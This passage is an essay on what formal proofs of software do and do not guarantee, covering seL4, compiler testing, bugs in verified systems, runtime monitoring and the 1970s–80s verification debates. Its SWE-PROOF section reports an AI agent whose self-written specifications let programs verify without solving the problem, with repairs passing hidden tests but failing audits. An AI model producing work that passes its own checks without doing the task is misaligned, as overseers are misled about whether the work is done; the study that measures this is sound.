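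If its assumptions hold, the theorem implies that the kernel never crashes, never follows a null pointer and always finishes an operation that a program requests. The model lets those programs do anything, so the result covers malicious ones too. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say the proof shows that the code has exactly the same bugs as its specification. They reply that the abstract specification is a third the size of the C code and easier to reason about. Slides from NICTA (2009), the research institute where most of the team worked, list "secure" among the things the proof does not imply. Proving security first requires defining what an attacker must not be able to do. The team later added proofs of integrity and confidentiality, but the confidentiality proof does not cover leaks through timing.

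### What seL4 still relies on

A system's trusted computing base is everything that a proof does not cover but that must work correctly for the proof to hold of the running system. In 2009, seL4's included the C compiler, the linker (which joins pieces of machine code into one program), the assembly code, the processor and the code that manages the processor's caches. It also included about 1,200 lines of start-up code, because the theorem applies to a kernel already in memory and in a correct initial state.

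Later work removed the compiler and linker from that list for some processor types. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool now proves that the machine code does what the C code does, provided the user compiles the kernel with suitable settings. An older page by the research group Trustworthy Systems limited this to moderate levels of optimisation. The tool relies partly on two solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, which the seL4 project rates below Isabelle in assurance. Still, for a compiler bug that changes the kernel's behaviour to go undetected, the tool would now have to miss it too.

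The theorem still depends on the other assumptions. The team once proved an earlier version of the start-up code correct against an executable specification, but the current theorem does not cover the start-up code. The assembly code, about 340 lines for ARM processors, has been thoroughly reviewed by hand but not proved correct. Devices that write to memory without going through the processor, as many network cards do, could overwrite the kernel, so the theorem holds only if there are none or if their drivers keep them under control. A machine's owner can check this condition, but first needs to know that it matters.

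### Searching verified software for faults

Leaving the compiler in the trusted computing base was risky. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) report on three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a generator of random C programs. Each generated program prints a checksum of its variables. The testers compile it with several compilers, run the results and compare the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differs from the rest, that compiler is probably wrong. This works only if the program has a single meaning under the C standard, so Csmith must avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and keep the result from depending on 52 kinds of choice that the standard leaves open.

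Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 new bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Of these, 79 were in GCC, which the seL4 team had assumed to be correct. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. For example, one version of GCC compiled a function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255 into code that returns true.

One of the 11 was CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its optimisations preserve a program's meaning. Csmith exposed six bugs that made CompCert produce wrong code. The proof did not cover the front end, which prepares the C text for the later stages, and all six bugs were there. For example, CompCert got the comparison −1 <= 1 wrong when the 1 came from a logical "and", because it did not treat the comparison as signed, as C requires. The developers then extended the proof to some of the front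 end.

Csmith also exposed a gap in the description of the PowerPC processor on which the proof relied. One instruction could hold only a 16-bit number, which can be no lower than −32,768. The description omitted this limit, so CompCert tried to put −44,432 in the instruction. The proof was valid for the processor as described. The assembler, a separate program, rejected the result.

Csmith found bugs in the optimising stages of every unverified compiler it tested, but found none in those of CompCert, a verified compiler, after about six years of processor time. This comparison is unusually informative because the same test was used on both kinds of compiler. It doesn't extend to features that Csmith left out, including floating-point numbers, recursion and memory allocated while a program runs.

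Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for faults in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three keep copies of data on several computers and have machine-checked proofs that the copies stay consistent, as each project defined consistency. The researchers read the code and specifications, wrote test cases and built a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets and made file operations fail. They also checked whether bugs found in one system, or in unverified systems, occurred in the others.

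They found 16 bugs, 11 of them in the shim layer, which connects the proved code to the operating system and the network. Chapar's proved algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its shim layer sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate packets. Verdi erased its old snapshot of the data before it had safely written a new one, so a crash at that moment lost data. Nine of the 11 bugs could make servers crash or hang, even though these systems are designed to survive crashes.

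Two more bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once, even if it arrived twice. The program did discard duplicates, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled this by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known of the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include the property. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. In Chapar, a client program asserted a condition it had just tested, so the assertion could never fail. The remaining three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of them could make a tool report success for an incorrect program.

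In more than eight months, the researchers found no bugs in the proved protocols, even though they looked specifically for them. Mature unverified systems have many such bugs, according to the same study. But three prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers may have missed faults elsewhere, such as in the operating system, because they concentrated on source code and specifications.

One crash in Verdi is hard to classify. The proof assistant Coq (now Rocq) had generated the faulty function from proved code. The function builds a list of missing entries for a server that has fallen behind. It calls itself for each entry, and each call leaves unfinished work in a region of memory called the stack. When a server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the stack overflowed. With enough memory, the function would have produced the correct list, and the proof did not include a memory limit.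 Fonseca and his co-authors count it as a bug in the runtime.

The most recent of these searches took one weekend. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a compression program, and proved parts of it correct in the proof assistant Lean. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from April 2026, describes an attempt to break it. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that the attacking AI agent would not give up after learning that the program was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that generate endless variations of input, for about 19 hours and 105,823,818 executions, with tools that detect misuse of memory.

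The agent found no memory fault in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n. A 64-bit counter starts again from zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so when n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum comes to 23. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes and tries to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them. A 156-byte ZIP file that gives a false size for its contents can trigger this. The agent also found that such a file could make lean-zip request more memory than the computer has and crash. Nobody had proved anything about the code at fault, which reads the archive's header.

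The absence of memory faults is weaker evidence for the proofs than it may appear, because Lean's type system already prevents many such faults, even in programs with no proofs. The proofs concern the output. One main theorem is that, for data under 1 GB, decompressing a compressed file returns the original. This is valuable, but a program that didn't compress anything could also satisfy it. lean-zip has further proofs about its compression format, and kirancodes.me lists no errors in the output.

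The table sorts the faults from the three searches by location. It omits a handful of crashes in CompCert itself.

| Verified software | Specification | Tools, libraries and runtime | The software's own unverified code | Proved code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 1 gap in the description of a processor | none reported | 6 | none found |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 2 | 5 (3 in verification tools, 1 in a library, 1 stack overflow) | 9 | none found |
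| lean-zip | none reported | 1 | 1 | none found |

The shim layers are also part of the trusted computing base, because the proved code relies on them. lean-zip's header code is not, because the theorem about compression is true whether or not that code crashes, though a crash there can still take down a user's server. The table suggests that testers of verified software should start where proved code meets everything else. Fonseca and colleagues built tests on that principle, which detected 13 of their 16 bugs.

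### When AI writes the proof

Writing seL4's abstract specification took about four person-months, and the proof took 11 person-years. AI provers are meant to reduce the work of proof. They search for a proof and pass it to a proof assistant to check, so a wrong guess wastes time but does not produce a false theorem unless the proof assistant itself has a fault. The work of writing a specification is harder to reduce, because nothing comparable checks whether a specification describes what somebody wanted.

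In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on 500 real problem reports from Python projects. The reports come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses hidden tests to check whether an AI agent has repaired the code. For each problem, they used AI agents to build a formal specification, a corrected program and a proof that the program meets the specification. In one case, the software cut off part of the data when drawing a graph. The specification requires every data point to lie inside the frame and each side of the frame to touch a point. The first condition alone would allow an enormous frame, so the second is needed, just as a specification for sorting must require the output to have the same elements as the input.

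They then tested one model, Claude Opus 4.8. Without help, it produced repairs that passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of the problems. AI auditors looked for inputs on which those repairs behaved differently from the human programmers' solutions. Repairs for only 58.2% of the problems also passed the audit, which means that nearly a third of the repairs that passed the tests failed it. Some of the failed repairs may be acceptable, since a repair can differ from the human one in a case the report never mentioned.

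When the agent had to write its own specification and verify a program against it, its success rate on the hidden tests stayed between 83.8% and 85.6%, depending on the verification tool. The rate rose to about 95% when the agent received a correct specification. Part of that gain came from learning which functions needed to change, but the specification still raised the success rate by 6.9 points more than that information alone did.

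For nearly every repair that passed the tests, the agent also produced a program that verified against the specification it had written. But auditors rejected about half of the specifications behind the successful repairs and 92% of those behind the unsuccessful ones. In a separate test of specification writing, the most common fault, found in 42.5% of cases, was leaving out part of the required behaviour. The agent typically described some functions correctly and ignored others that the report also concerned. A program could then pass verification without solving the problem, just as a sorting program that always returns an empty list satisfies a specification that requires only sorted output.

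Ma and colleagues say that their route from a verified program to a working repair is not itself a proof. It depends on axioms, which here are unproved statements about existing functions that the new code calls. They test each one by running the real function on many inputs. The route also depends on the verified program matching the Python patch that the project runs. For the corrected programs they supply with the benchmark, they compared the two on at least 100,000 generated inputs. Under two of the three tools, this comparison required another translation, written by an AI agent, which they call the weakest link in the guarantee. AI auditors judged the remaining cases.

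A project on cryptographic code divided the work similarly. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) translated parts of existing Rust programs into Lean, wrote specifications and tried to prove that the code met them. Their closest match between code and mathematics is for a step that combines two values of a polynomial. They proved that the Rust version computes the function defined in a mathematical library and that none of its 13 arithmetic operations overflows. The proof requires all inputs to be smaller than a prime number p whose square fits into 64 bits, which the surrounding program has to ensure.

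The AI prover Aleph proved two theorems about another function, which decides how far to shrink a problem in each round of a calculation. The first says that the result never exceeds a set maximum, and the second that it never exceeds the distance to the final size. The published version of the second theorem covers only calls in which no further input is due to join. A function that always returned zero would satisfy both theorems. Klaus and colleagues stated six theorems about the function in this part of the project. Their overview of what they proved lists six, but four still end in "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. They report that Aleph and a second prover, Aristotle, were good at routine steps of this kind, while people still had to choose the specifications and find loop invariants.

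Accepting the proofs also requires trusting the translation from Rust. Klaus and her co-authors cite an independent analysis that found differences in meaning between some Rust code and the output of Hax, one of their two translation tools, and they kept to a simple part of the language where they consider it reliable. The other tool, Aeneas, couldn't process some of the production code, so the polynomial step in their theorem is a simplified rewrite of the library's function. They describe the two as equivalent, but the proof covers only the rewrite.

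## Can a proof say anything about the physical world?

Both checks are deductions from descriptions of physical things, such as how well a robot's brakes grip or what a processor does with each instruction. In the 1980s, two critics argued that this limits what any such proof can establish. The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith held that no proof connects a description with the thing it describes. The philosopher James Fetzer went further, concluding that nobody can verify a program that runs on a real machine.

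### Smith and the rising moon

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, signalled a massive Soviet missile attack, with a stated certainty of 99.9% according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015). The cause was the moon, which had risen and was reflecting the radar's signals. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, recounts that the people who met to assess the threat did not believe the warning, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York.

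Nobody had proved the warning system correct, but Smith argues that a proof would not have helped. Designers begin with a model of the problem, which keeps some features of the world and leaves out the rest. Some traffic lights, for example, detect waiting vehicles by the metal in them, so they often fail to respond to bicycles. Smith once saw cross-traffic get a green light while a tractor was still halfway across the junction, because the tractor was slower than the designers had assumed.

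The designers then write a specification and a program, both in terms of the model. A proof of correctness shows that any system that obeys the program will satisfy the specification, so the proof compares two descriptions. Logicians have a precise theory of how descriptions relate to models. Smith knew of no theory of how models relate to the world, though he thought systems commonly fail at this point. At Thule the program worked as the model required, but the designers had not allowed for the moon. Smith wanted computer scientists to call what they prove "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

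He also doubted that people can write down everything they want. His example is a contract for a refrigerator that keeps its contents between 3 and 6 °C. The buyer would not be happy with a cool plastic bag, or with a refrigerator that flings out projectiles when someone opens the door, but is unlikely to exclude either in writing. The contract is also too strict, because a good refrigerator will violate it if a customer puts a working toaster inside. To fix this, the buyer also has to describe how people will use the refrigerator.

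Simulation can't show that a model matches the physical world, because a simulation contains only what the modellers put in it. A simulation of the Thule radar that left out the moon would have produced no false alarm. Smith thinks only use in the real setting tests the model, and nobody can try out a defence against nuclear missiles that way.

Some of Smith's supporting claims are out of date. He put the limit of program proof at several hundred lines, and the seL4 team later verified a much larger program. But his main argument does not depend on program size, and it also applies to the requirements check. To deduce that the station raises the alarm only for missiles, the designers would have needed an assumption such as "only missiles return echoes like these". There is good reason to write W down, since somebody who read that assumption might have thought of the moon, but the deduction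 would have been just as valid if nobody had.

Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, objects that Smith generalises too far. A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers has a purely mathematical requirement, so its designers don't need an approximate model of anything. A description can also leave something out without being false. "My jacket is red" may be exactly true although it omits the pockets. Ladkin also borrows George Berkeley's argument that if people had access to the world only through their models, they could never judge whether a model resembled it. Since they do judge this, they must have some more direct access, and could sometimes put what they observe straight into the specification.

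These objections defeat the claim that every specification distorts its subject. They apply less to robots and radars, whose designers rely on approximations such as constant deceleration. Berkeley's argument supports inspecting the aisle, but an inspection is not a proof. Ladkin himself regards requirements as the weak point, and accepts that nobody may be able to establish precisely whether the requirements for a missile-warning system match what people want.

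### Fetzer and the program as a physical cause

Fetzer published *Program Verification: The Very Idea* in September 1988 in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals. One of his targets was Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification, who had called programming an exact science in which people can, in principle, deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. Fetzer's argument runs roughly as follows:

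1. A deductive proof can give certainty about abstract things, such as numbers.
2. An algorithm is an abstract procedure, so people can prove that it is correct.
3. A program that a machine can execute is part of a physical system, in which it causes things to happen.
4. People can learn what a physical system will do only from experience, which never gives certainty.
5. So no proof can guarantee how a program will perform when it runs.

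The proof of insertion sort, for instance, is about lists of numbers, so it cannot rule out that an overheated chip will print 3 before 2. Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

Rapaport's (2012) bibliography of the debate, *Can Programs Be Verified?*, lists fourteen letters about Fetzer's article that the magazine printed in 1989. In the angriest, *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and complained that Fetzer was attacking a goal nobody held, since many technical papers had carefully stated the limits of proofs. Fetzer replied that he was attacking Hoare's account, which was a straw man only if Hoare's own position was one.

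Hoare's words give each side some support. He called programming an exact science, but he also wrote, in a passage that Rapaport reproduces, that proofs about a program, its compiler and the hardware would allow predictions "with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics". That concedes much of what Fetzer says about physical machines. The sentence about an exact science was missing a phrase when the logician Jon Barwise quoted it in 1989, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, pointed out that Hoare had written of executing a program "in any given environment". Barwise answered that the phrase left the matter open, because computer scientists use "environment" both for the physical surroundings and for a mathematical object that represents them.

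Other critics addressed the gap between the abstract and the physical. In one of the letters, William Bevier and two colleagues argued that engineers can describe a computer down to its logic gates. They admitted that a physical gate does not always behave like the corresponding function in logic, but thought the difference small enough to make Fetzer's objection unimportant. They argued that denying any relation between the two would mean denying that mathematics can usefully describe anything physical. *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) makes a similar point using the example of Newton, who proved theorems about a mathematical model of the planets that people could then test against observation. Paulson, who co-signed one of the letters, thinks Fetzer's argument works only against somebody who wants to abandon testing altogether.

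*Fetzer* (Ladkin, 2019), a post to a mailing list on system safety, gives the shortest reply to the claim that nobody can verify any program. To verify a program is to compare it with a specification, and some specifications are logically true. Every program on every machine satisfies "it sends the stop command or it does not", so the claim is false. But this specification is of no use to the people in the aisle, because it rules nothing out.

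### Reading the proof as a conditional

Barwise proposed to settle most of the dispute by treating the results of applied mathematics as conditional. If the axioms are true, so are the theorems; if a model fits the thing it represents, theorems about the model correspond to facts about the thing. Usually nobody can prove the "if" part mathematically, but people can have good evidence for it. Barwise found that both sides of the debate made the mistake of treating a model as the thing itself, which he called the "Fallacy of Identification".

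The two checks already have this form, since M, P ⊨ S applies only when the processor works as M describes. On this reading, Fetzer was right that we cannot be certain about the physical machine, because only experience can support M. But this does not mean the proof has no bearing on that machine. In a newsgroup post, Fetzer protested that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. If so, he was objecting to the word "guarantee", and the practical question is how good the evidence for the premises is.

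Engineers can use a conditional proof to put an upper limit on the chance of a collision. Suppose the warehouse's engineers judge that on a given day there is a 0.1% chance that the computer will not behave as M and P describe, and a 2% chance that something in W will be false. If both proofs are valid, the robot can hit someone only if at least one of these happens. The chance of a collision that day is therefore at most 2.1%, and it may be much lower, because a false assumption often does no harm. Nearly all of the 2.1% comes from W, so further work on the program or the processor would hardly reduce it.

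Barwise expected models of computers to be better than most models, because people build computers and understand them well. He expected models of a program's surroundings and users to be far worse, since they might have to cover a user's beliefs about the program, her wishes and how accurately she can move a mouse. The gap in CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor suggests that he may have been a little too confident about computers.

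The seL4 team's practice fits the conditional reading, because the team uses tests to gather evidence about matters the theorem does not cover. Gerwin Klein told Paulson that the team still tests code that the proof assumes is correct, as well as timing and how the kernel works with other software. They also test whether the verified code's interface is what people intended.

Ladkin describes a practical use for the "if" part. Suppose programmers have proved that the software does P when the hardware works. The specification for the whole system can then be "either the hardware has failed or P". If P is false, the owner knows to call a hardware engineer, not the programmers. Ladkin treats human operators the same way, specifying how the system behaves if they follow their instructions. In the warehouse, however, the owner needs to find out before the robot reaches anyone that a premise has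 failed.

### Testing the model while the robot drives

Smith noted that machines can get feedback about their models. A robot arm that reaches for a wheel on a conveyor belt can use cameras or force sensors to find out whether the wheel was where its model predicted. But he said that learning from such feedback requires adequate senses, the ability to assess and revise, and "the luxury of recovering from minor mistakes and failures".

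Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer built feedback of this kind into a formal method, which they describe in *ModelPlex* (2016). They start from a proof that a model is safe, of the same form as the proof about ACAS X:

init → [model*] R

If the starting conditions are true, R is true after any number of rounds of the model. From the model they derive a test for the real machine. It compares two successive observations and determines whether the model allows a step from one to the other. If v is the robot's speed at one scanner reading and v⁺ its speed at the next, the question is whether, starting from v,

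⟨model⟩ (speed = v⁺)

The angle brackets mean "after at least one possible run of one round". The full formula has an equation for every quantity that the model can change. A robot cannot search through all possible runs ten times a second, so a theorem prover reduces the formula to plain arithmetic before the robot starts.

Take the warehouse robot once its brakes are working. W contains the assumption that they slow it by at least 2 m/s², and a reading arrives every 0.1 s. If the deceleration is a, the speed after one interval is v − 0.1a. The model allows the step if there is some a of at least 2 for which v⁺ = v − 0.1a. Solving for a gives 10(v − v⁺), and this is at least 2 exactly when

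v − v⁺ ≥ 0.2

The test no longer contains the unknown a, so it needs only a subtraction and a comparison. While the robot brakes, its speed must fall by at least 0.2 m/s between readings, unless it stops first. A fall from 2.0 to 1.8 m/s passes, but a fall from 2.0 to 1.9 m/s fails because the robot braked at only 1 m/s². Every simplification is a step in a proof, so any pair of observations that passes the test is a transition the model allows.

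The theorem about this test is that R is true in the latest observed state if the model is provably safe, the first observed state meets the starting conditions, every pair of successive states has passed the test, and the quantities that the model treats as fixed have stayed fixed. Each pass corresponds to one round of the model, so n passes in a row correspond to a run of n rounds, and the safety proof covers every such run.

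Mitsch and Platzer derive a similar test for the controller's decisions, which the machine applies before a command reaches the motors or brakes. This test would catch the error of the programmer who mistook millimetres for centimetres. At the first reading of 1,700 or less, the model requires a stop command but the program sends none, so the test fails and the robot can brake anyway. Engineers can therefore use an unverified controller, as long as they have verified the model and derived the test from it. When either test fails, the machine switches to a fallback, a simple action separately shown to be safe.

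This is the best technical answer to Smith so far, because it replaces a prediction with a measurement. The original proof assumes the brakes will achieve 2 m/s² on every floor for as long as the robot is in service. The run-time theorem assumes only that they have done so at each step up to now, which the robot has checked.

But this check relies on the robot's own sensors. If the wheels lock on a wet floor, a sensor that counts their turns reports a speed of zero while the robot slides on at nearly 2 m/s, and the readings pass the test. Engineers can make the slide less likely to go undetected by including the scanner in the model. As the speed falls from 2.0 to 1.8 m/s, the distance to a stationary pallet should shrink by 0.19 m, and a larger change would reveal the slide. Neither sensor detects forklift tines above the scanner's beam. If the robot hits them while braking for something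 else, the sudden stop passes the speed test because the test only requires a deceleration of at least 2 m/s².

Ordinary measurement error also makes testing harder. If each speed reading may be off by up to 0.05 m/s either way, a true fall of 0.2 m/s can appear as anything from 0.1 to 0.3 m/s. To be sure that the true fall is large enough, engineers have to require a measured fall of 0.3 m/s, and a robot with good brakes will then often fail the test.

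The test can also fail too late to prevent a collision. Suppose the cold-store floor allows a deceleration of only 1 m/s², and an object is 1.7 m away when the robot sends the stop command. The brakes take effect 0.25 s later, with 1.2 m left. At the reading 0.3 s after the command, the speed should have fallen by 0.1 m/s after 0.05 s of braking. It has fallen by only 0.05 m/s, so the test fails. The object is now about 1.1 m away, but the robot needs 1.9 m to stop on this floor, so it hits the object at roughly 1.3 m/s. The theorem still holds, because the collision happened after the test failed. To avoid the collision, the fallback would have had to slow the robot at more than 1.7 m/s² from the moment the test failed, which the floor does not allow.

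So the fallback needs its own safety proof, with its own assumptions, and it must still be available when the test fails. A warehouse robot can at least try to stand still, but an aircraft has no equivalent fallback, and at some points in the ACAS X table no advice would have passed the safety condition.

Mitsch and Platzer address late detection with a third test, which checks in advance whether a command would remain safe if the physical behaviour departed from the model by up to a stated amount. For the robot, engineers might allow for a deceleration as low as 1 m/s². At 1.5 m/s, the robot would then cover at most 0.15 m between readings, 0.375 m before the brakes take effect and 1.125 m while braking. The total of 1.65 m is within the 1.7 m threshold, so a robot that keeps to 1.5 m/s will stop in time on the slippery floor. It could even wait to adopt that limit until it fails the test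 during a routine stop, with nothing in its way. But 1 m/s² is another domain assumption, and the robot would need 2.775 m on a patch of ice that halved the grip again.

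## Why is proof of correctness called a social process?

A conditional proof helps only people who have reason to believe that its deduction is sound. They can check a short argument, such as the one about insertion sort, for themselves. But the seL4 proof runs to 200,000 lines, and hardly anybody will read it all. In the late 1970s, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proofs about real programs would never convince anyone, because people come to believe a proof by reading it and working with it. This objection differs from Fetzer's later one, which was about physical machines.

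### How mathematicians come to believe a theorem

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, argues that mathematicians usually believe a theorem because colleagues have read its proof, refereed it, discussed it, put it in their own words, generalised it, used it and connected it with other theorems, not because the proof could be translated into formal logic. The three first made the argument at a conference in 1977.

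De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) published a longer version under the same title in *Communications of the ACM*. Both versions stress how fallible proofs are. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. In a more recent case, American and Japanese topologists announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find an error in the other's. Opinion shifted only when a third group's proof supported the American result.

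In steps, the argument is:

1. A mathematical proof is a message to other mathematicians, and it may be wrong.
2. Mathematicians gain confidence in a theorem as others read its proof, rework it and build on it.
3. They do this only for theorems that interest them, and those are mostly simple to state.
4. A proof that a program meets its specification is long, tedious and about that program alone, so nobody reads it or builds on it.
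5. Such a proof therefore cannot earn confidence in the way a theorem does, and people must either take it on faith or disregard it.

De Millo and his co-authors imagine a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". They thought such a message could do harm. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, expected people to verify every Euclid program, so they made no special provision for run-time errors, and nothing would contain the damage if a verified program failed anyway.

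The 1977 paper ended with the more hopeful proposal that proofs about general-purpose components, which many programmers reuse, might attract enough readers for the social process to work. In 1979 the three still recommended reuse, but as a way to make software reliable without proving it correct.

### Does a proof need readers?

In November 1979, the magazine printed eleven letters under the heading *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Most of the letter writers were delighted with the article, but Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist at SRI International, objected that a theorem either can or cannot be derived from a set of axioms, and that nobody should decide its correctness "by a general election".

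Lamport is right about what makes a theorem true, but De Millo and his co-authors were mainly describing how people find out whether it is true. At most one of the two groups of topologists could be correct, whatever their colleagues thought. The third proof gave other mathematicians a reason to believe the American result, but it did not make the result true. Lamport's practical proposal was also quite close to that of De Millo and his co-authors. The magazine checked such things as indentation and comments before publishing programs. Lamport wanted it to ask programmers for the kind of argument that convinces mathematicians.

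W. D. Maurer, who taught program verification at George Washington University, objected to the fourth step on two grounds. He denied that verifications are always too dull to share. One of his colleagues could not work out why a certain program for sorting 100 numbers always stops. The program compares two neighbours in the list. If they are in order, it moves up one place. If not, it swaps them and moves down one place, except at the start of the list, where it moves up instead. To prove that it stops, one needs a whole number that is never negative and gets smaller at every step. The current position, I, goes both up and down, so it can't be that number on its own.

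Maurer had left and was about a mile down the interstate when he thought of counting U, the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are in the wrong order. Swapping two neighbours that are out of order reduces U by exactly 1. The quantity that works is

2U − I + 99

Without a swap, I rises by 1, so the quantity falls by 1. With a swap, 2U falls by 2 and I falls by 1, so the quantity again falls by 1. At the start of the list, I rises after a swap instead, and the quantity falls by 3. The quantity is never negative, because I is at most 99 whenever the program makes a comparison. Maurer drove back to tell his colleague.

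De Millo, Lipton and Perlis replied that this story proved their point. They said Maurer could think about an eleven-line sorting program on the road because it was compact and interesting, and they doubted that he would do the same for a report-writing routine in accounting software.

His other reply has lasted better. Nobody reads the machine code that a compiler produces, he pointed out, because people trust the compiler, and he hoped that they would come to trust verifiers in the same way. Proof assistants have largely fulfilled that hope. De Millo and his co-authors had said in advance that such trust would be "blind faith", but it need not be. Thousands of people use the same proof assistant on unrelated problems, so the program that checks the proofs gets the readers, critics and repeated use that a single 20,000-line proof will never have. The social process moves from the proof to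 the checker. (Another of the letters, from Harvey Abramson, asked who would then verify the verifier.)

### Certificates and explanations

The second step assumes that the social process works well in mathematics. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, accept that people develop proofs and programs socially, but doubt that readers can always check them. Thomas Hales used extensive computation to prove the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. After three years, the referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* believed the proof but could not check it thoroughly. The journal published a short version and put the unreviewed computer code on its website. Hales then started a project to check the whole proof formally.

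The Kepler conjecture is famous and easy to state, so its referees had every incentive to persevere. A short statement can need an enormous proof, although De Millo and his co-authors had linked simple statements with proofs that people will read. Asperti and colleagues note that in any given logical system, there is no limit to how much longer a statement's shortest proof can be than the statement itself.

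They suggest separating two purposes that a written proof has traditionally served together, certifying that a statement is true and explaining why it is true. A computer can take over the certification, leaving the explanation to people. In 2009 certification was still laborious. Hales estimated that it took a week's work to turn one page of a mathematics textbook into a form that a computer could check.

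In *A Polemical Overreach?* (Lipton, 2019), written forty years after the original article, Lipton has mixed feelings about that article but still thinks that proofs must explain. His best example is Maryna Viazovska's proof of another sphere-packing result, in eight dimensions. According to the mathematician Henry Cohn, several people understood her proof within days, and within a week he and others were working with her to extend the method to 24 dimensions. Lipton finds that response far more exciting than the one to Hales's result. He also doubts that a formal proof would end the long argument over Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture in number theory.

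This seems right about mathematics. It matters less to a warehouse owner, who wants the robot to stop and doesn't need its proof to lead to new theorems. But engineers do need an explanation when they change the program, because they have to know which invariants the change may break.

### Changing programs and long specifications

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also made arguments that do not depend on how dull the proofs are. One is that real programs change constantly, and altering a single line can wreck a large system. They saw no reason to believe a verification would carry over to a program "only one single line different from the original". Maurer answered that unchanged procedures keep their preconditions and postconditions, so most of the proof survives. He expected the change in the proof to be bigger than the change in the program, "but not that much bigger".

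The seL4 team's experience falls between the two, since one small change took them less than a person-week to re-verify and another took about a person-year. Maurer was right that much of a proof can survive a change, but the effort needed to redo the rest depends on how many invariants the change affects, and the number of altered lines is a poor guide to that.

Specifications were the other difficulty. An algorithm for finding the greatest common divisor has a short specification that has been stable for centuries, but the payroll program of the French national railways had to handle more than 3,000 pay rates, including different ones for uphill and downhill travel. People's needs are also informal while a program is formal, so somebody has to get from one to the other by an informal step that no proof covers.

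Defenders of verification largely agreed on this point. Maurer distinguished program correctness from specification correctness and wrote that "we have no way of proving what users want". He expected a verified program to go wrong by doing exactly what its specification says, for example by sending out a cheque for $0.00 because the specification did not rule it out. Richard Hill, who had spent ten years on statistical software, wrote that he could not recall one case in which a proof of correctness would have been useful. Programmers could fix ordinary bugs fairly easily, but errors in a specification were worse because neither tests nor proofs against that specification could reveal them, and correcting them often meant rewriting much of the system.

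Their less discussed claim is that a proof has value only if people derive the specification and the program independently. When a program fails, programmers correct either one by consulting the other until the two agree. The claim is too strong if taken literally, because the seL4 team adjusted both and their proof still exposed many defects in the C code. But a specification and a program from the same source can share a mistake. In SWE-PROOF, for example, an AI agent verified its programs against specifications it had written, and auditors rejected many of those specifications.

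### The VIPER dispute

In the 1980s engineers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a laboratory of the British Ministry of Defence, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for safety-critical uses. They described it at several levels. The top level defines what each instruction does to the processor's registers and memory. The next divides the work of an instruction into major steps. The third models the chip's main blocks, and the last describes the circuits.

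Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, used the proof assistant HOL to prove that the two highest levels agree. She then did part of the work of relating the top level to the block model. For the levels nearest the physical chip, the laboratory relied on other methods, including simulation. So no unbroken chain of formal proof connected the top-level specification to the circuits. Cohn said so in print, and added that nobody can reason logically about a physical chip or a designer's intention, only about descriptions of them.

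The publicity for VIPER was less careful and presented the processor's design as proven. Charter Technologies, a British company that had acquired commercial rights to VIPER, sold little of it. In 1991 the company sued the Ministry of Defence, alleging among other things that the claims about proof had misled it. Charter went into liquidation before the High Court heard the case, so the court never ruled on what counts as a proof.

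The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who wrote the history of the VIPER affair, found that specialists disagreed about what counts as a proof. Some accepted only a complete formal derivation. Martyn Thomas, the head of a British software company, objected that by this standard most of mathematics is unproved, and said the social process of proof was good enough for him. On his definition, VIPER's design might well count as proved. But a customer also needs to know which descriptions somebody has compared, and by what method. A customer who saw only the word "proven" would not have this information, which specialists could find in Cohn's papers.

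### What people still have to read

When a proof assistant accepts a proof, nobody has to read the steps, but somebody still has to read the statement it proves and every definition that statement uses, and decide whether the statement matches what people meant. Lipton asks in his 2019 essay, "Who proves that the specification is correct?" A formal proof of that would require another formal statement, which somebody would also have to read.

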